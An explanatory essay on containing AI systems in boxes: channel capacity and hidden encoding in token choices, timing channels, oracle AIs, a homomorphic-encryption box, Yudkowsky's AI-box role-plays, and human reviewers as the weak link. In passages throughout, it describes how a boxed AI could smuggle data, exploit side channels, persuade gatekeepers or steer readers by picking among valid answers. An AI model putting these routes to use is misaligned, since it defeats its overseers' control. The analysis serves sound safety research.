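If a box allows N different answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ N bits. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000^500 different answers of 500 tokens, so each can carry at most

500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits

A yes or no carries one bit.

Most of those 500-token answers are gibberish, which a reviewer would notice. But suppose ten different tokens would read naturally at every point in the answer. The model could use each choice of token to encode a digit, so the answer could hold 31 sixteen-digit card numbers while looking like ordinary gardening advice. An accomplice who knew the code could recover them. A second program could reword the answer before anyone saw it, which would probably scramble the code but preserve the answer's meaning, including any bad advice.

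| What the box allows | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 20 fault codes | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| 500 tokens, ten natural choices for each | 10^500 | 1,661 bits |
| Any 500 tokens | 10^2,500 | 8,305 bits |

Suppose a drug factory uses a model to decide whether each batch needs a second inspection. Before installing it, an engineer can consider both possible outputs. A wrong "yes" wastes an hour, and a wrong "no" leaves a batch with only one inspection, so the engineer can make sure the first is good enough by itself. The engineer doesn't need to know how the model decides or whether it is trying to deceive anyone. Nobody could do the same for free text, because checking 10^500 possible answers at a billion a second would take about 10^483 years.

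The factory loses the model's explanation. If the model detects that one ingredient came from an unusual supplier, it can only output "yes", and the inspector has to look for the cause without that information. Twenty fault codes would help and would still be few enough to review one by one, but they wouldn't cover a fault that nobody had thought of.

A yes-or-no box can also carry more than one bit per answer if its designer is careless. If the model can choose when to answer, and an observer can distinguish 1,000 different delays, each answer carries up to 11 bits. Software can prevent this by releasing every answer after the same delay, which is an example of Lampson's masking. Silence counts as a third answer unless the software replaces it with a default. At 100 questions a day, even a box limited to one bit per answer could release 36,500 bits in a year, more than four unrestricted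 500-token answers could carry. Permitted answers can also combine into a forbidden one.

### Oracles

Some researchers hoped to make a very capable AI safe by building it as an oracle AI, which would only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this idea in *Thinking inside the box* and found that "even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges". Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists control methods from their paper and a related one by Roman Yampolskiy. Operators might give the AI no control over machinery, limit what it can read and write, and periodically reset its memory. They might also run it first in a virtual world, where it could reveal any bad intentions without doing harm.

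Resetting the memory follows Lampson's rule that a confined program must not keep information from one use to the next. It would stop the oracle from holding back part of a message to send later. The virtual world is less dependable, since the oracle might recognise it as a test.

An oracle can do damage without hiding a message or lying. Suppose developers reward one for correct predictions, and someone asks it whether a certain bank will fail this month. The oracle answers "yes", the answer becomes public, and customers rush to withdraw their money. The bank fails and the oracle gets its reward. Limiting the number of bits in an answer restricts how much secret information can leave, but it doesn't limit the answer's consequences, since a single bit was enough to cause this bank run.

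A chatbot without tools is roughly an oracle, so companies know how to build one. Agents are not oracles, so a company that wanted the protection of an oracle would have to give up most of what it uses agents for.

### Cryptographic boxes

Paul Christiano proposed a way to hide an AI's calculations from the outside world until its answer has passed a test. His proposal uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

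RSA, an older encryption method, already allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied. With a toy key, it encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 55, so 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. A stranger who has only the encrypted numbers can multiply 8 by 27, divide by 55 and get a remainder of 51, which is the encrypted form of 6. The stranger has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing the 2, the 3 or the 6. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a "fully homomorphic" method, which allows any calculation on encrypted data.

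In Christiano's design, the AI runs entirely in encrypted form on computers that don't have the key. A test, also running in encrypted form, checks the AI's encrypted answer. The operators first decrypt the test's one-bit verdict, then decrypt the answer only if it passed. If the AI could affect its surroundings in any way that a computer could detect, it would have broken the encryption. The AI can't signal by slowing the machine, as the program in Lampson's example does, because the computer performs the same operations whatever the hidden data are.

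The design depends on keeping the key secret, and a computer that uses the key may leak it through radio emissions. *FHE Can't Save Us*, which later argued against the idea, describes a version that also encrypts the AI's training and evaluation and deletes any model that fails. It warns that containing a sufficiently advanced system means closing every possible leak, including electromagnetic emissions and heat patterns. Christiano also acknowledged that the methods known at the time were very inefficient.

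More basically, someone has to write the test. Christiano wanted the AI to design a second AI that a program could certify as friendly, but nobody has such a program. The box works much better for a problem with one correct answer that a program can recognise, because the AI can then only give that answer or withhold it. If 1,000 answers would pass, the AI can choose among them, which gives it about ten bits of influence over whoever reads the result.

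### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected boxes to fail because of the people guarding them. In 2002 he began testing this in a game whose rules he published. One person plays an AI in a box and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide in advance never to release the AI, and receives a small payment for holding out. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words doesn't count.

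Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Justin Corwin then ran 26 trials, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to the Alignment Forum, gatekeepers released Yudkowsky and Corwin on "many - but not all - occasions", but the site gives no count of Corwin's wins.

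Yudkowsky won three of five games, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if we treat the five gatekeepers as a random sample. They weren't a random sample, because he at first played only people who argued for boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while his later opponents were mostly curious. Corwin ran more trials, but they would be more useful if we knew how many he won.

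Yudkowsky also refused to publish the conversations. He reasoned that readers would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them, and that they couldn't say this without knowing what it was. But the secrecy means nobody can check whether a gatekeeper was persuaded, bored or curious to see what would happen, or use the conversations to train better gatekeepers. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

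Other players have been more open. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives a long account of a win. One reader commented that someone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what that gatekeeper did, a reaction Yudkowsky had predicted. The same reader still thought the game showed convincingly that an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to talk its way out. Tuxedage found the original rules lacking and wrote new ones in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, so later results may not be comparable with earlier ones. People may also be more likely to write about a surprising result, such as the one in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, than about a game in which the gatekeeper refused for two hours.

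Giving in is easier in the games than with a real box, because the gatekeeper loses only a few dollars and endangers nobody. But the AI player also has a harder job than a real AI might, being only human, having little time and being unable to give the gatekeeper a working cure for a disease. The games are good evidence that some people who expect to resist persuasion don't, but we can't infer much from them about how often a trained guard would give in to a capable AI.

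Researchers who study persuasion can test far more people and publish their methods. In one experiment, described by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in the newsletter Import AI, a language model was more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. It was better at steering people towards both true and false answers. Changing someone's answer to a question is much easier than getting a guard to break a rule, but a misleading adviser may only need to change answers.

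People may open the box without any persuasion from the AI. AISI, for example, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. A company under pressure to get more work out of a model has similar reasons to relax its restrictions.

### The reader as part of the system

The bank customer who put her savings into a single fund didn't let anything out of a box. She read an answer and acted on it. Her case illustrates a general argument against sealing a model in:

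1. A box confines a model's effects only if it can block every route from the model to the outside world.
2. A useful answer changes what its reader does.
3. The reader can move money, run programs and talk to other people, and the box doesn't control any of this.

If the argument is right, the reader is part of the system, and no technical barrier can confine the effects of an answer. Lampson's rule for a similar case was that when a confined program calls another program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Applied to a person, the rule means that either the box has to control what the reader does next, or the operators have to trust the reader not to be misled. Few companies would accept that control, and the role-plays give some reason to doubt that readers can be trusted in this way.

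Adding more reviewers can help or hurt, depending on how many of them must approve an action. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of falling for a misleading answer, and that their errors are independent. If any one of them can approve the action, the chance that someone does is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If all five must agree, the chance is one in 100,000. Shared errors would make unanimous approval more likely than this, as with copies of a model that check each other's work. Yudkowsky's rules allow only one gatekeeper, but he suggested a committee as a variation for others to try.

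The argument is correct about free-form advice, but it makes all answers seem equally dangerous. Readers have to trust the model only for what they can't check. If someone asks for the factors of 8,051 and the model replies "83 and 97", anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer, regardless of how honest or clever the model is. Readers can set a test that the answer has to pass, even though they can't mask the answer in Lampson's sense.

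A formal proof works similarly. A proof checker, a small conventional program, verifies each step, so mathematicians need to trust only the checker and their own statement of the theorem. To reduce the model's influence further, they could have the checker report just "proved" or "not proved" and never read the proof. They would learn that the theorem is true but not why, which for many would defeat the purpose.

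Many practical problems have a large number of valid answers, each easy to check. A program can confirm that an exam timetable never puts a student in two rooms at once, but millions of timetables might pass. The model could choose one that gives a favoured group more time to revise. The school could leave the model less choice by asking for the timetable with the fewest exams on consecutive days. But checking that no better timetable exists may be about as hard as finding the best one, so the school would again be trusting the model.

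When no program can check an answer, a person can sometimes check it against a source that the model didn't write. For example, a nurse can look up a suggested dose in the hospital's drug guide before giving it. This works if checking the answer is much quicker than working it out. It works badly for a question such as whether one company should buy another, because a proper check would mean doing the whole analysis again.

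The company can ask narrower questions instead, such as which of its contracts would end if the sale went through. A lawyer can check each contract the model lists against the original, but would have to read all the others to find out whether the model had left any out.
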